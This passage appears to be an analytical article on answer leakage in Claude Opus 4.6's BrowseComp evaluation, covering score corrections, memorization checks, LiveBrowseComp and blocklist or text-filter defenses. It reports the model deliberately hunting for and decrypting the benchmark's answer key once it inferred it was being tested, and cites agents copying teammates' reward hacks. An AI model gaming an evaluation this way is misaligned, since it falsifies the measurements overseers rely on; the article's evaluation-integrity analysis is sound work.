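The division of labor could also matter. The orchestrator cannot open pages, so it depends on what its subagents report. If a subagent reports an answer without mentioning that it came from a leaked list, the orchestrator may treat it as an ordinary research finding. A subagent told to find source code may not know what the code is for. Neither Anthropic's card nor the second-hand reports show how often this happened.

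Agents might also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on programming tasks after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. But the task instructions forbade the cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, did not copy it in any of 84 cases.

Other effects could work in the opposite direction. A team of subagents may find the real answer sooner and stop before it reaches a leak or suspects that it is being tested.

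The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the two set-ups differ in their token limits and context management as well as in the number of agents. The Decoder gives a token count for only one of the flagged runs (about 30 million), and Anthropic's card does not give the number of subagents or tokens for any of them. A better test would give both set-ups the same total number of tokens, run each several times and apply the same screen to all the transcripts.

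### Whether it was cheating

Anthropic calls the BrowseComp cases "unintended solutions", but in February it called similar cases on Humanity's Last Exam "instances of cheating".

According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not regard the behavior as a security problem, because it had not restricted the model's search. The Decoder summarizes this as "Not an alignment failure", meaning the model did not act against its developer's intentions. But Anthropic acknowledged a concern about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially in long and expensive runs.

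Anthropic's view has some support, because it asked the model to find an answer on the web and the answer key was on the web. But in the two deliberate runs, the model had worked out that it was taking a test, and a person in that position would not need a written rule to know that the answer key was off limits. Anthropic also mentions updating a blocklist, which shows that it already had one and did not want the model to reach certain pages. However, a blocklist only limits the tools and does not set rules for what the model may do.

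Government evaluators use definitions that do not require an intent to deceive. The two decryption cases clearly meet Hamin and Edelman's, in which a model exploits a gap in the test and so invalidates the measurement. The nine chance finds are less clear, because "exploits" seems too strong a word when the answer appears in the model's first search result.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, uses a definition that depends more on the rules. A model cheats if it does something forbidden or outside the scope of the task to reach its goal by a shortcut. This would exclude most chance finds, but it would cover all 18 deliberate searches, including those that failed, if the answer key was outside the scope of the task. AISI's cybersecurity tests have a defined scope, but Anthropic reportedly set no limits on the BrowseComp search.

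Asking the model might not settle the matter. When AISI asked models about their conduct in its own tests, they often said that actions AISI classed as cheating were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, logged the case in its AI incident monitor as *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*. The monitor lists it as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, which has already caused harm. The entry describes the behavior as "a misuse of the system", but this carries little weight because the explanation is labeled as AI-generated and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

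The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* calls Anthropic's account of what happened "disinformation". The model did not break any encryption in the usual sense, because it used a key that anyone could read in the test's code. That makes the feat less impressive, but it doesn't change the fact that the model took its answers from the answer key.

Which runs to count depends on the definition. Someone studying the model's conduct would start with the 18 deliberate searches, including the 16 that failed, and would probably set aside the nine chance finds. For the score, those nine matter as much as the two decryption cases, and no correction is needed for the 16 failures. BrowseComp is supposed to measure how often a model can find a well-hidden fact through research. A copied answer is not evidence of that ability, even if the model found it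 by accident and broke no rule.

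## Correcting the score

After Anthropic found the runs with leaked answers, it scored them using one rule for single-agent runs and another for multi-agent runs. Both scores happened to fall by three questions.

### How Anthropic made the corrections

For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the three newly flagged answers as incorrect and did not rerun the questions. A score of 83.97% on 1,266 questions means 1,063 correct answers. Subtracting three leaves 1,060, or 83.73%.

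For the multi-agent runs, Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and ran the 11 flagged questions again. This time the model got 8 of them right. It had 1,099 correct answers before the correction, so the new total was

1,099 − 11 + 8 = 1,096

and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The equal reductions are a coincidence. The single-agent score lost credit for all three of its flagged answers, while the multi-agent score lost credit for three of its 11. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by 0.87 points.

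The size of the reductions also confirms that each score comes from one run per question. Anthropic usually averages five runs for the results in its main summary table. Three changed answers would have lowered a five-run BrowseComp average by only 0.05 points.

Anthropic does not explain why it used two rules. Marking answers wrong was its existing practice on Humanity's Last Exam. Saving compute is unlikely to be why it didn't re-run the single-agent questions, because three runs at the full limit of 10 million tokens would have used about 2% of the tokens in one pass through BrowseComp. Anthropic may have thought the choice unimportant, since three questions could change the score by at most 0.24 points.

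Sonnet 4.6's corrections on the same day appear to follow the same pattern. Its single-agent score fell by nine questions, which matches the number of flagged cases. Its multi-agent score fell by only seven questions, although 11 cases were flagged, which implies the model got four right on the second attempt. Opus 4.6 got eight right, but with only 11 questions for each model, the difference could be due to chance.

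### Four ways to score a flagged answer

Any rule for flagged answers amounts to a decision about how many of them to credit. The score is

(*C* − *k* + *r*) ÷ *n*

where *C* is the number of answers originally graded correct, *k* is the number of those that were leaked, *r* is the number of leaked answers that still get credit, and *n* is the number of questions. For the multi-agent runs, *C* is 1,099, *k* is 11 and *n* is 1,266.

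| Rule | Multi-agent score | What it assumes about the 11 questions | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cases in | 1,099 ÷ 1,266 = 86.81% | The model would have answered all of them without the leaks | Too high |
| Mark them wrong | 1,088 ÷ 1,266 = 85.94% | The model would have answered none of them | Too low |
| Run them again | 1,096 ÷ 1,266 = 86.57% | The leaks are gone and a new attempt is a fair substitute | Either way |
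| Drop the questions | 1,088 ÷ 1,255 = 86.69% | The model would have done as well on them as on the rest | Too high if they are harder than the rest |

In re-runs without the leaks, Opus 4.6 solved eight of the 11 questions and failed three. Its corrected score should therefore be lower than if the cases are left in, but higher than if all 11 are marked wrong.

Marking answers wrong has the advantage of requiring no guess about what the model would have done. The 1,088 answers are those the model gave in the original test without a known leak. The published total of 1,096 adds eight answers from second attempts. A developer who wants a cautious figure could reasonably choose 85.94% if it applied the same rule to every score in the comparison.

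The single-agent score is probably a little too low for the same reason. If the model could have answered two of the three flagged questions without help, roughly the success rate of the multi-agent re-runs, its score would be 83.89% instead of 83.73%.

Re-running the questions comes closest to measuring what BrowseComp is meant to test, but only if the blocklist works. When Opus 4.6 could not read one copy of the encrypted answer key, it found another on Hugging Face. It could have done something similar in a re-run, and Anthropic does not say whether it screened the new transcripts. An undetected leak would make the corrected score too high.

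A re-run can also give the model an extra chance. The Decoder reports that the model decrypted the answer key in two runs. In both, it had already tried ordinary research for a long time without success. Running those questions again gave it a second honest attempt, while it had only one attempt at each of the 167 questions it originally got wrong. This matters less for the nine questions where the model reportedly found a leaked answer by chance. In at least one, the leak was in the first search result, so the model had hardly begun its research.

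The corrected score could also be too low, because Anthropic re-ran only the questions that the model had answered correctly with a leak. If failed searches for the answer key caused the model to get other questions wrong, those errors remain in the score.

With only 11 questions, chance also affects the score. Another set of re-runs could easily have produced six correct answers or ten, for a score between 86.41% and 86.73%. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by running each flagged question several times and scoring it by the share of attempts that succeed.

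Dropping the 11 leaked questions gives the same score as crediting the model with 9.5 of them, because it got 86.7% of the other questions right. It actually got eight right (73%), which is slightly lower. The leaked questions may have been harder than average, but even if they were not, the model would get eight or fewer right about 17% of the time. Pang and colleagues found that other models scored 47% to 76% with leaks blocked, so Opus 4.6's 73% is near the top of that range.

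Dropping questions also changes the test, and if each model loses a different set, their scores no longer cover the same questions. A fair comparison would remove every question that leaked to either model, but outsiders cannot do this for Anthropic's scores because the company has not published which questions it flagged.

Anthropic could also have rerun the whole test with the new blocklist. That would treat every question alike, but chance alone could easily change the score by more than three questions. Correcting individual answers makes the effect of the leaks much easier to see.

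Anthropic did rerun everything for some other tests. When it released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it re-evaluated its earlier models on CharXiv Reasoning, a test of understanding scientific charts, using a new grading model and giving the grader the tested model's reasoning along with its answer. Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% without tools, down from 68.5% in its own system card. Anthropic attributes the lower score mainly to including the reasoning. This seven-point change is almost 30 times the size of the BrowseComp correction and was unrelated to leaked answers.

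### How the rules affect the multi-agent lead

In the revised card, Anthropic writes that the multi-agent set-up beat the best single-agent score by "2.8%". The difference is 2.8 percentage points, or about 3.4% in relative terms. The lead was the same in the original version, because each score lost three questions in the revision. Using the same rule for both set-ups would usually produce a smaller lead.

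| Rule | Single-agent | Multi-agent | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (marked wrong, run again) | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.84 |
| Leave the cases in | 83.97% | 86.81% | 2.84 |
| Mark them wrong in both | 83.73% | 85.94% | 2.21 |
| Run them again in both | 83.73–83.97% | 86.57% | 2.61–2.84 |
| Drop them from both | 83.93% | 86.69% | 2.77 |

The leads are calculated from the unrounded scores. The row for rerunning the questions gives a range because nobody knows how many of the three single-agent questions the model would have answered on a second attempt.

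Marking the flagged answers wrong in both set-ups reduces the lead from 36 questions to 28. This rule needs no further runs, but it penalizes the multi-agent set-up more heavily, since the model could find most of that set-up's flagged answers legitimately. The best estimate of the lead is probably between 2.6 and 2.8 points, the range for rerunning the questions in both set-ups.

Even that range may be slightly too high, because the three single-agent cases are only those that Anthropic's original screening missed. If Anthropic had already marked other single-agent answers wrong, re-running those too could raise the single-agent score and reduce the lead.

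For Sonnet 4.6, the mixture of rules slightly increased the multi-agent lead, from 7.90 to 8.06 points. Marking all flagged answers wrong would have reduced the lead to 7.74 points. The choice of rules hardly matters for Sonnet 4.6 because the lead is so large, but it accounts for more than a fifth of the published lead for Opus 4.6.

### How the correction compares with sampling error

A test with 1,266 questions cannot measure a model's ability exactly. Another 1,266 questions of the same kind would include some that happened to suit the model better or worse. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is approximately

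√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. For the corrected multi-agent score, this is

√(0.8657 × 0.1343 ÷ 1,266) ≈ 0.0096

or 0.96 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points either way. The margin for the single-agent score is about 2.0 points. Anthropic does not include these margins in its account of the BrowseComp results.

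The correction of 0.24 points (three questions) is therefore about an eighth of the sampling error (about 24 questions). Even the gap between the highest and lowest multi-agent scores in the table of rules, 0.87 points, is less than half the sampling error.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble a random sample of those the writers might have produced. It describes how well the score represents the model's ability on such questions in general. If Anthropic ran the same 1,266 questions again, the score would probably vary less, because many are consistently easy or hard for the model.

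Sampling error matters more for the multi-agent lead. If the two set-ups had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 2.8 points. The published lead of 2.84 points would just exceed that margin and the lead of 2.21 would not, so the choice of scoring rule would determine whether the lead was statistically significant.

This calculation is too pessimistic because both set-ups answered the same questions and probably failed many of the same ones. In a question-by-question comparison, which would account for this, even the smaller lead would be significant if the set-ups' results differed on fewer than about 200 questions. That would be true if the single agent also failed at least half of the questions that the multi-agent set-up failed. This seems likely, but Anthropic has not published the results for individual questions.

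### Why a small correction still matters

Sampling error can make a score too high or too low, but a leaked answer can only turn a wrong answer into a right one. Averaging the results of many runs would reduce sampling error, but it would not remove the effect of a leak that the model finds in most of them.

The effect of retrieved answers ranged from almost nothing to about five points among the models that Pang and colleagues tested, and an uncorrected score doesn't show how large it is. Anthropic's correction shows that the cases found so far account for little of Opus 4.6's score.

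Publishing the number of cases is as useful as changing the score, because it lets outsiders calculate the score under a different rule, as in the tables above. A new score with no explanation would not have shown that Anthropic treated the two set-ups differently.

Small differences also matter more as models approach the maximum score. In April, Anthropic judged that BrowseComp was close to saturation with its search tools, meaning the test had little room left to show improvement. The leaderboard in Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, last updated on 28 May 2026, ranks Opus 4.6 ninth with 83.7%. The next model down has 83.4%, so the gap is about the size of the correction, though Opus 4.6 would also be ninth with its old score. Sampling error makes such close rankings unreliable, but people still use them to choose models.

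The corrected score of 83.73% still has a margin of error of about two points, and its second decimal place is useful mainly for calculating the number of correct answers.

### Which scores Anthropic did not recheck

The improved screening did not cover the other points on the chart of scores at different token limits, but the chart's main conclusions still hold. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when both used the same average number of tokens. A few leaked answers could not explain a difference that large, but they could affect comparisons between neighboring token limits whose scores differ by less than a point.

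The changelog also has no correction for DeepSearchQA, a 900-question test that requires the model to compile complete lists of answers. Opus 4.6 took this test with the same kinds of web tools. Anthropic does not say whether it applied the improved screening to those runs, so the lack of a correction is not evidence that they were free of leaks.

### Whether the corrected scores replaced the old ones

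Some later publications use the corrected BrowseComp score, but old figures still appear. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic compares the new model's 86.9% with Opus 4.6's corrected 83.7%. The same card still lists Opus 4.6's old score on Humanity's Last Exam, but the error makes no practical difference because Mythos Preview scored 64.7%.

The corrected BrowseComp score makes Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 look slightly larger, at 3.2 points instead of 2.9. The comparison may favor Mythos Preview, because Anthropic does not describe screening its BrowseComp runs for retrieved answers. The card also calls 83.7% the "best" Opus 4.6 score, but that is true only of single-agent runs. The multi-agent set-up scored 86.57%, almost as high as Mythos Preview.

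Sources outside Anthropic also differ in which score they give. AllThings.How's summary of Opus 4.7 results lists Opus 4.6 at the corrected 83.7%. The Decoder reported 84% at the February launch, which is still correct to the nearest whole percent. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.6 vs 4.5 Benchmarks (Explained)* gives the old score of 84.0% and calculates a gain of 16.2 points over Opus 4.5. With the corrected score, the gain would be about 15.9 points.

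| Publication | Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, single-agent | Another corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview card | 83.7% (corrected) | Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam: 53.1% (old) |
| Steel.dev | 83.7% (corrected) | Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp: 74.7% (old) |
| AllThings.How | 83.7% (corrected) | None listed |
| The Decoder, launch report | 84% (fits both scores) | Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam: 53.1% (old) |
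| Vellum | 84.0% (old) | None listed |

Steel.dev labels Opus 4.6's score as "revised" but still lists Sonnet 4.6 at 74.7% instead of 74.0%. For Opus 4.6, it cites Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to a newer model, Mythos Preview. For Sonnet 4.6, it cites the original launch post. The Opus correction therefore seems to have reached the leaderboard through the Glasswing announcement rather than the changelog. If a model isn't used in later comparisons, a correction to its score may not spread at all.

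Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.6 shows its benchmark scores in an image. In the text, Anthropic gives no BrowseComp score and does not mention the correction, but it still describes Opus 4.6 as better than any other model on the test. The correction did not affect that claim, because Opus 4.6 led rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 77.9%, by far more than 0.24 points. Newer models have since made the claim out of date.

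Old copies of the system card also cause confusion. An intermediate version, between the original and the one with the March corrections, has a changelog that ends on 10 February, before Anthropic corrected either test. Readers can identify the corrected card by its changelog entry dated 6 March. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview card links to the original version in its section on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long texts.

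Anthropic has continued to use changelogs for corrections. On 3 June 2026, six days after releasing Opus 4.8, it changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the multi-agent section of the Opus 4.8 card. No score changed, but anyone comparing the cost of those runs with another model's before the correction would have used the wrong token limit.

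## Checking for answers learned in training

Anthropic's screening and corrections cover only answers that the model found during the test. A model may also be able to answer a question from its training, because the training data included either the question and answer or enough about the subject to work the answer out.

When a model learned the answer in training, its transcript can look like good research. The model thinks of a candidate, searches for its name, opens ordinary pages that confirm the clues and submits the answer. It never opens a leaked copy, so a screen for retrieved answers has nothing to flag. BrowseComp is especially vulnerable because its answers are much easier to check than to find. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that search agents finished a noticeable group of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, and that this group largely disappeared when the questions depended on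 recent facts.

A blocklist doesn't help either, because it cannot remove what the model has already learned. The same web pages can cause both problems, since a crawler that gathers training data can collect the papers in which Opus 4.6 reportedly found leaked answers. The encryption on BrowseComp's published answers makes them useless to a crawler, but it doesn't cover readable copies elsewhere.

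Opus 4.6 probably had little exposure to BrowseComp answers during training. BrowseComp came out in April 2025, and Anthropic trained the model on public web data up to May 2025. The training data also included non-public and internally generated material, for which the system card gives no end date. Anthropic writes in general terms that it tries to keep test answers out of training data and that this "is not an exact science". It warns that contamination may have inflated the model's 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The card's BrowseComp section has no such warning and no result without tools.

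### The no-tools test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a check of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It thought some BrowseComp answers had leaked online and had probably entered the model's training data, but it could not easily identify them. It therefore gave the model the questions with no tools and thinking turned off. Mythos Preview answered 24.0% correctly, or about 304 of the 1,266 questions.

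Some of those answers came from reasoning, which a model can do in the text of its reply even with thinking off. In transcripts of more than 5,000 tokens, Anthropic saw the model systematically explore possibilities using what it knew. Among the other transcripts, "only 15.1% of answers were correct", and Anthropic considers this the better upper bound on memorization.

The wording leaves it unclear whether 15.1% is a share of all questions or only of those with short transcripts. If it is a share of all questions, the model gave about 191 correct answers in short transcripts and 113 in long ones. If it is a share of those with short transcripts, the model gave fewer than 191 correct answers in short transcripts and correctly answered more than 24% of the questions with long ones.

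Anthropic reasons that a model doesn't need to work out a memorized answer, so the answer should appear quickly. This is plausible, but length is a rough way to separate memory from reasoning, because a model may write at length before giving a memorized answer or reason only briefly to reach a new one.

A short correct answer may be a good guess. BrowseComp answers are mostly names, so a random guess is much less likely to be right than on a multiple-choice exam. But a model that knows a lot about universities might recognize the one that fits the clues without having seen the question. Answers like this make 15.1% an overestimate of memorization, but it is still valid as an upper bound.

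Recall in a long transcript is a bigger problem because it could make the bound too low. The model might remember the answer at once and then write several pages checking it against the clues, or reason for a long time and remember it at the end. Anthropic describes the second pattern elsewhere in the same card. On one SWE-bench problem, Mythos Preview developed and tested its own fix before it seemed to "recall" the official one, and its final code contained the official fix's exact helper functions. A reader judging that transcript by its length would probably have mistaken it for independent work.

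The 5,000-token cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Results at several cut-offs, like those Anthropic published for its SWE-bench filter, would show whether the 15.1% changes much at 2,000 or 10,000 tokens.

The 24.0% figure is a safer bound because it includes the long transcripts, but it isn't a strict limit on how much memory could help. A model might recognize a name in a list of search results even if it couldn't produce that name unaided.

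Anthropic used a more direct method for the chart test CharXiv Reasoning. It found most of the test's question-and-answer pairs in its training data, so it rewrote 100 items by hand to change the answers while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview did better on the rewritten items than on the originals, which suggests that memorization added little to its score. Rewriting BrowseComp questions this way would be hard because changing one clue could leave a question with no answer or with several. The writer would have to research almost a new question each time.

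Anthropic left out a third test, MMMU-Pro. It had found many of the test's images in its training data and could not easily create equivalent questions to measure the effect. Anthropic kept the BrowseComp score but warned readers to keep the contamination check in mind.

### Why neither figure can be subtracted from the score

Subtracting 24.0 from Mythos Preview's 86.9% with tools would leave 62.9%, but that would be the score without prior knowledge only if the model had no chance of finding any of those answers by searching. It would probably have found many of them. The amount that memory adds to a score is roughly

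*m* × (1 − *s*)

where *m* is the share of questions whose answers the model remembers and *s* is the share of those it would have solved by search anyway. Nobody has measured *s* for Mythos Preview. As an illustration, with the success rate of Opus 4.6's re-runs (eight out of 11) and *m* at 15.1%, memory would add about 4 points. If search would have found 90% of the answers, it would add 1.5 points. Both figures are well above the 0.24 points that Anthropic deducted from Opus 4.6's scores for retrieved answers, though they describe a different model and start from an upper bound.

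*LiveBrowseComp* also shows that knowing more answers doesn't raise the final score by the same amount. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, they scored 73.0% and 69.8%. MiniMax's lead shrank from 24 points to about three, presumably because DeepSeek could look up much of what MiniMax already knew. The paper calls the difference between a model's scores with and without tools its "search contribution", but this understates what search can do for a model that already knows many answers.

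Having tools can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a search returned nothing useful and the model replaced a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information". Mythos Preview may therefore have missed some questions with tools that it answered correctly without them. The settings also differed, since Anthropic ran the test with tools at maximum effort and with thinking on.

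None of this gives a figure for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is a later and more knowledgeable model, which scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.6. So Opus 4.6 would probably score below 24% on BrowseComp without tools, but that is a guess. Running the whole test without tools to check would take about 6 million tokens, at 5,000 per question, compared with 1.4 billion for a full pass with tools.

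The missing figure matters most when comparing the two models. Mythos Preview's 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6's corrected single-agent score is about 40 questions, and a difference in remembered answers could account for much of that. Mythos Preview also used an average of 226,000 tokens per question, about a fifth as many as Opus 4.6. This may well be an efficiency gain, as Anthropic presents it, but a model that recalls the right candidate answer from training also needs fewer searches.

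### LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* directly examines whether search agents are searching or verifying what they already know. The researchers call the second pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". It includes relying on both memorized test answers and general knowledge that lets a model guess the answer to a question it has never seen. Removing test questions from the training data would not remove that general knowledge. Because the knowledge is useful to people who want answers, it is a problem mainly for tests meant to measure search.

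The researchers first removed all tools. They then gave the models a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of the test with a fixed collection of pages, but removed the pages that supported the correct answer. Finally, they wrote a new test with 335 questions that depend on recent, obscure facts. The table shows the six models with results at every stage.

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting pages | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop between the two tests |
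|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 points |

In the first two columns, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts was right, while the next two show the average over four attempts. The first method is much more generous, since a model that gets a question right a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of getting credit for it.

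The no-tools scores are high partly for this reason and partly because the models were instructed to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. Thinking was off for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on for the Kimi and GLM models, and not controlled for MiniMax M2.5, so MiniMax's lead in the first column may come as much from the settings as from what it learned in training. None of these scores is directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 24.0%.

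#### Searching without the supporting pages

Every model did worse without the supporting pages than it had with no tools, and the average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The researchers conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that they drop a correct guess or follow a false lead when they find no confirmation.

The difference in instructions could explain part of this. Under the standard prompt, the search agents had to research rigorously and cross-check against credible sources, while under the no-tools prompt the model only had to guess. A search agent that withholds an answer it cannot support is therefore following its instructions. Some of the remaining pages also looked relevant but were unhelpful, which makes an agent more likely to follow a wrong lead than in an ordinary failed search.

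The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page, and that share rose above 60% later in the runs. When an agent retrieved a page supporting the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

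These figures are weaker evidence of memorization than they may seem, because proposing a candidate and checking it is a sensible way to work on a BrowseComp question, and most of the candidates are wrong. A better test would count the runs in which the model searched for the *correct* answer by name before any page had mentioned it. Anthropic could do this with the transcripts it already has, although some of those cases would be good guesses rather than memorization.

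#### Questions about recent facts

For the new test, the researchers took recent entries from six public databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They discarded widely reported events and had people write questions that nobody could answer without a fact from the previous 90 days. In one example, the answer is the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026, and the clues describe its two production companies and its director. Three people then tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

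All 11 models scored below 2% on these questions without tools. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the drops in the paper's results range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only Anthropic model in the study, fell from 69.3% to 41.4%.

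The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of prior knowledge. They argue that the new questions are no harder than BrowseComp's. They report that people using web search solved 31% of the new questions, almost the same share as on BrowseComp, in similar amounts of time.

Prior knowledge probably explains some of the drop, but the table suggests it doesn't explain all of it. For five of the six models, the drop is larger than the share of questions the model could answer without tools, even with four attempts. The sixth, MiniMax M2.5, had by far the most prior knowledge but a smaller drop than GLM 5.1. Partial knowledge could account for some of the gap, since what a model learned in training may help it find an answer it can't give from memory. The tests also cover different mixes of subjects, and search engines may cover obscure pages from the last few weeks poorly. The researchers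 used a single search service for all the models and acknowledge that another might give different results.

They also argue that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new test. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, rising from last place to sixth. But Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both tests, and the rank correlation was 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order).

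The new questions will become less useful for this check as models' training data comes to cover early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and its Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so their training data may already include some of the facts that the models in the study could not have learned in training.

### No-tools checks on other tests

Test writers can also run a no-tools check before they publish. *RECON* (2026), which introduces a test of how well agents combine information from long documents, gave its 1,604 draft questions to two OpenAI models and one Google model without the documents. The researchers removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly.

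The models were told to abstain unless they were confident, the opposite of the instructions in *LiveBrowseComp*. This makes a lucky guess less likely to count as knowledge, but it also misses questions whose answers a model partly knows. Allowing a model to abstain therefore better measures what it knows with confidence, while asking it to guess gives a better upper bound on what it could already know. Anthropic does not describe the instructions it gave Mythos Preview, so it is unclear which of these measures its 24.0% is closer to.

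A check before publication also covers only the models available at the time. BrowseComp's question writers made sure that leading models failed their questions in 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview could answer almost a quarter of them from memory and reasoning alone. Developers would have to repeat the check for each new model to track how many questions it can answer without tools. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports BrowseComp scores of 88.0% for a single agent and 93.3% for its best multi-agent set-up, but its BrowseComp sections give no score without tools.

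## Keeping answers out of reach during the test

A developer cannot easily remove an answer that a model learned in training, but it can try to stop the model from finding one during the test. The options range from hiding a few web pages to writing a new set of questions. Smaller changes keep scores comparable with older ones but generally leave more leaked answers within the model's reach.

The smallest change would be to tell the model not to look for the test's answers. *Benchmark Contamination* doesn't count this instruction as a control, because it works only if the model follows it. It also wouldn't stop a model from finding leaked answers by chance, which reportedly happened in nine of Opus 4.6's 11 multi-agent cases.

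### Blocking known sources

Anthropic's software compares each web address with the patterns on a blocklist, ignoring slashes and capitalization. If the address contains any pattern, the search and page-fetching tools do not return the page. A pattern can cover a single forum thread or an entire site.

The Opus 4.6 card includes the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam but not the one for BrowseComp, which Anthropic updated before it re-ran the 11 flagged questions. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, from May 2026, includes both blocklists.

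| Card and test | Number of patterns | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 27 | Hugging Face, sites about the exam, homework-help sites, research papers, single posts and articles |
| Opus 4.8, Humanity's Last Exam | 40 | The same kinds of pages, with more papers and several GitHub projects |
| Opus 4.8, BrowseComp | 14 | Hugging Face, the test's official files and code, research papers, a few single pages, any address containing the test's name |

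Many entries for Humanity's Last Exam cover a single page, such as a post on X or a discussion on Hacker News. This suggests that Anthropic added pages as it found them, so the list will always lag behind new leaks. In February the list had no entry for the exam's own GitHub page, but Anthropic had added one by May.

Anthropic also changed how it blocks papers. The older list needed three patterns per paper, one for each format on the preprint server arXiv. The newer one uses only the paper's identification number, which also blocks copies on other sites if their addresses contain that number.

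Broad patterns also block harmless pages. The list blocks all of Hugging Face, including documentation and articles unrelated to BrowseComp. The pattern for the site's short address, "hf.co", also matches any ".com" site whose name ends in "hf".

If a blocked page has evidence for a question, the model must find that evidence elsewhere or it will probably get the question wrong. Blocking can therefore lower a score even if leaks had not inflated it. Anthropic could estimate this effect by checking its blocklist against the supporting pages that Chen and colleagues collected for 830 BrowseComp questions, but it does not report doing so.

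In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined the effect of blocking only Hugging Face, using Humanity's Last Exam and two other question-answering tests. They found that for about 3% of the questions, search agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from that site. Blocking the site reduced accuracy on those questions by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the overall score would fall by less than half a point. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face was not the only source of leaks.

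Answers can leak from sites with no obvious connection to AI tests. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch copied an answer from Chegg, a homework-help site. Anthropic's lists for Humanity's Last Exam cover three similar sites but not Chegg.

Outsiders can spot such gaps only if the developer publishes its list, and few do. *Benchmark Contamination* includes an audit of 38 system cards, test papers and evaluation reports. In 21 of them, the model could have picked up answers during the test, but only one fully described the controls against this. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed on this item, so the count is approximate.

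Evaluators could also limit searches to pages from before April 2025, when BrowseComp came out. The test asks about fixed historical facts, so a search of those pages should still find the evidence. However, search engines' date filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them on forecasting questions, where a page from after the cut-off can reveal the outcome. At least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some publishers had updated old articles, and some old pages displayed links to newer content. The rates for BrowseComp could be quite different, but a dependable cut-off would require copies of pages saved before that date.

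### Blocking any page that names the test

Anthropic added a text filter when it tested Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp. The tools withhold the content of any search result or fetched page if that content contains "browsecomp", regardless of capitalization.

With this filter, Anthropic doesn't need to know in advance where the leaks are. Papers that quote a BrowseComp question usually name the test, so the filter would probably have stopped most of Opus 4.6's nine chance finds. The filter may also be why the address list for BrowseComp is much shorter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A text filter suits BrowseComp because its name is an invented word that rarely appears in unrelated text.

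The filter misses pages that give a question and its answer without naming the test, or that write the name as two words. It would also miss an encrypted answer file if the readable part didn't contain the name, so the address list still has to cover the places that host these files. Both layers act on search results and fetched pages. The model's own code could bypass them if it could download files directly, and Anthropic's description of the filter doesn't rule out such downloads.

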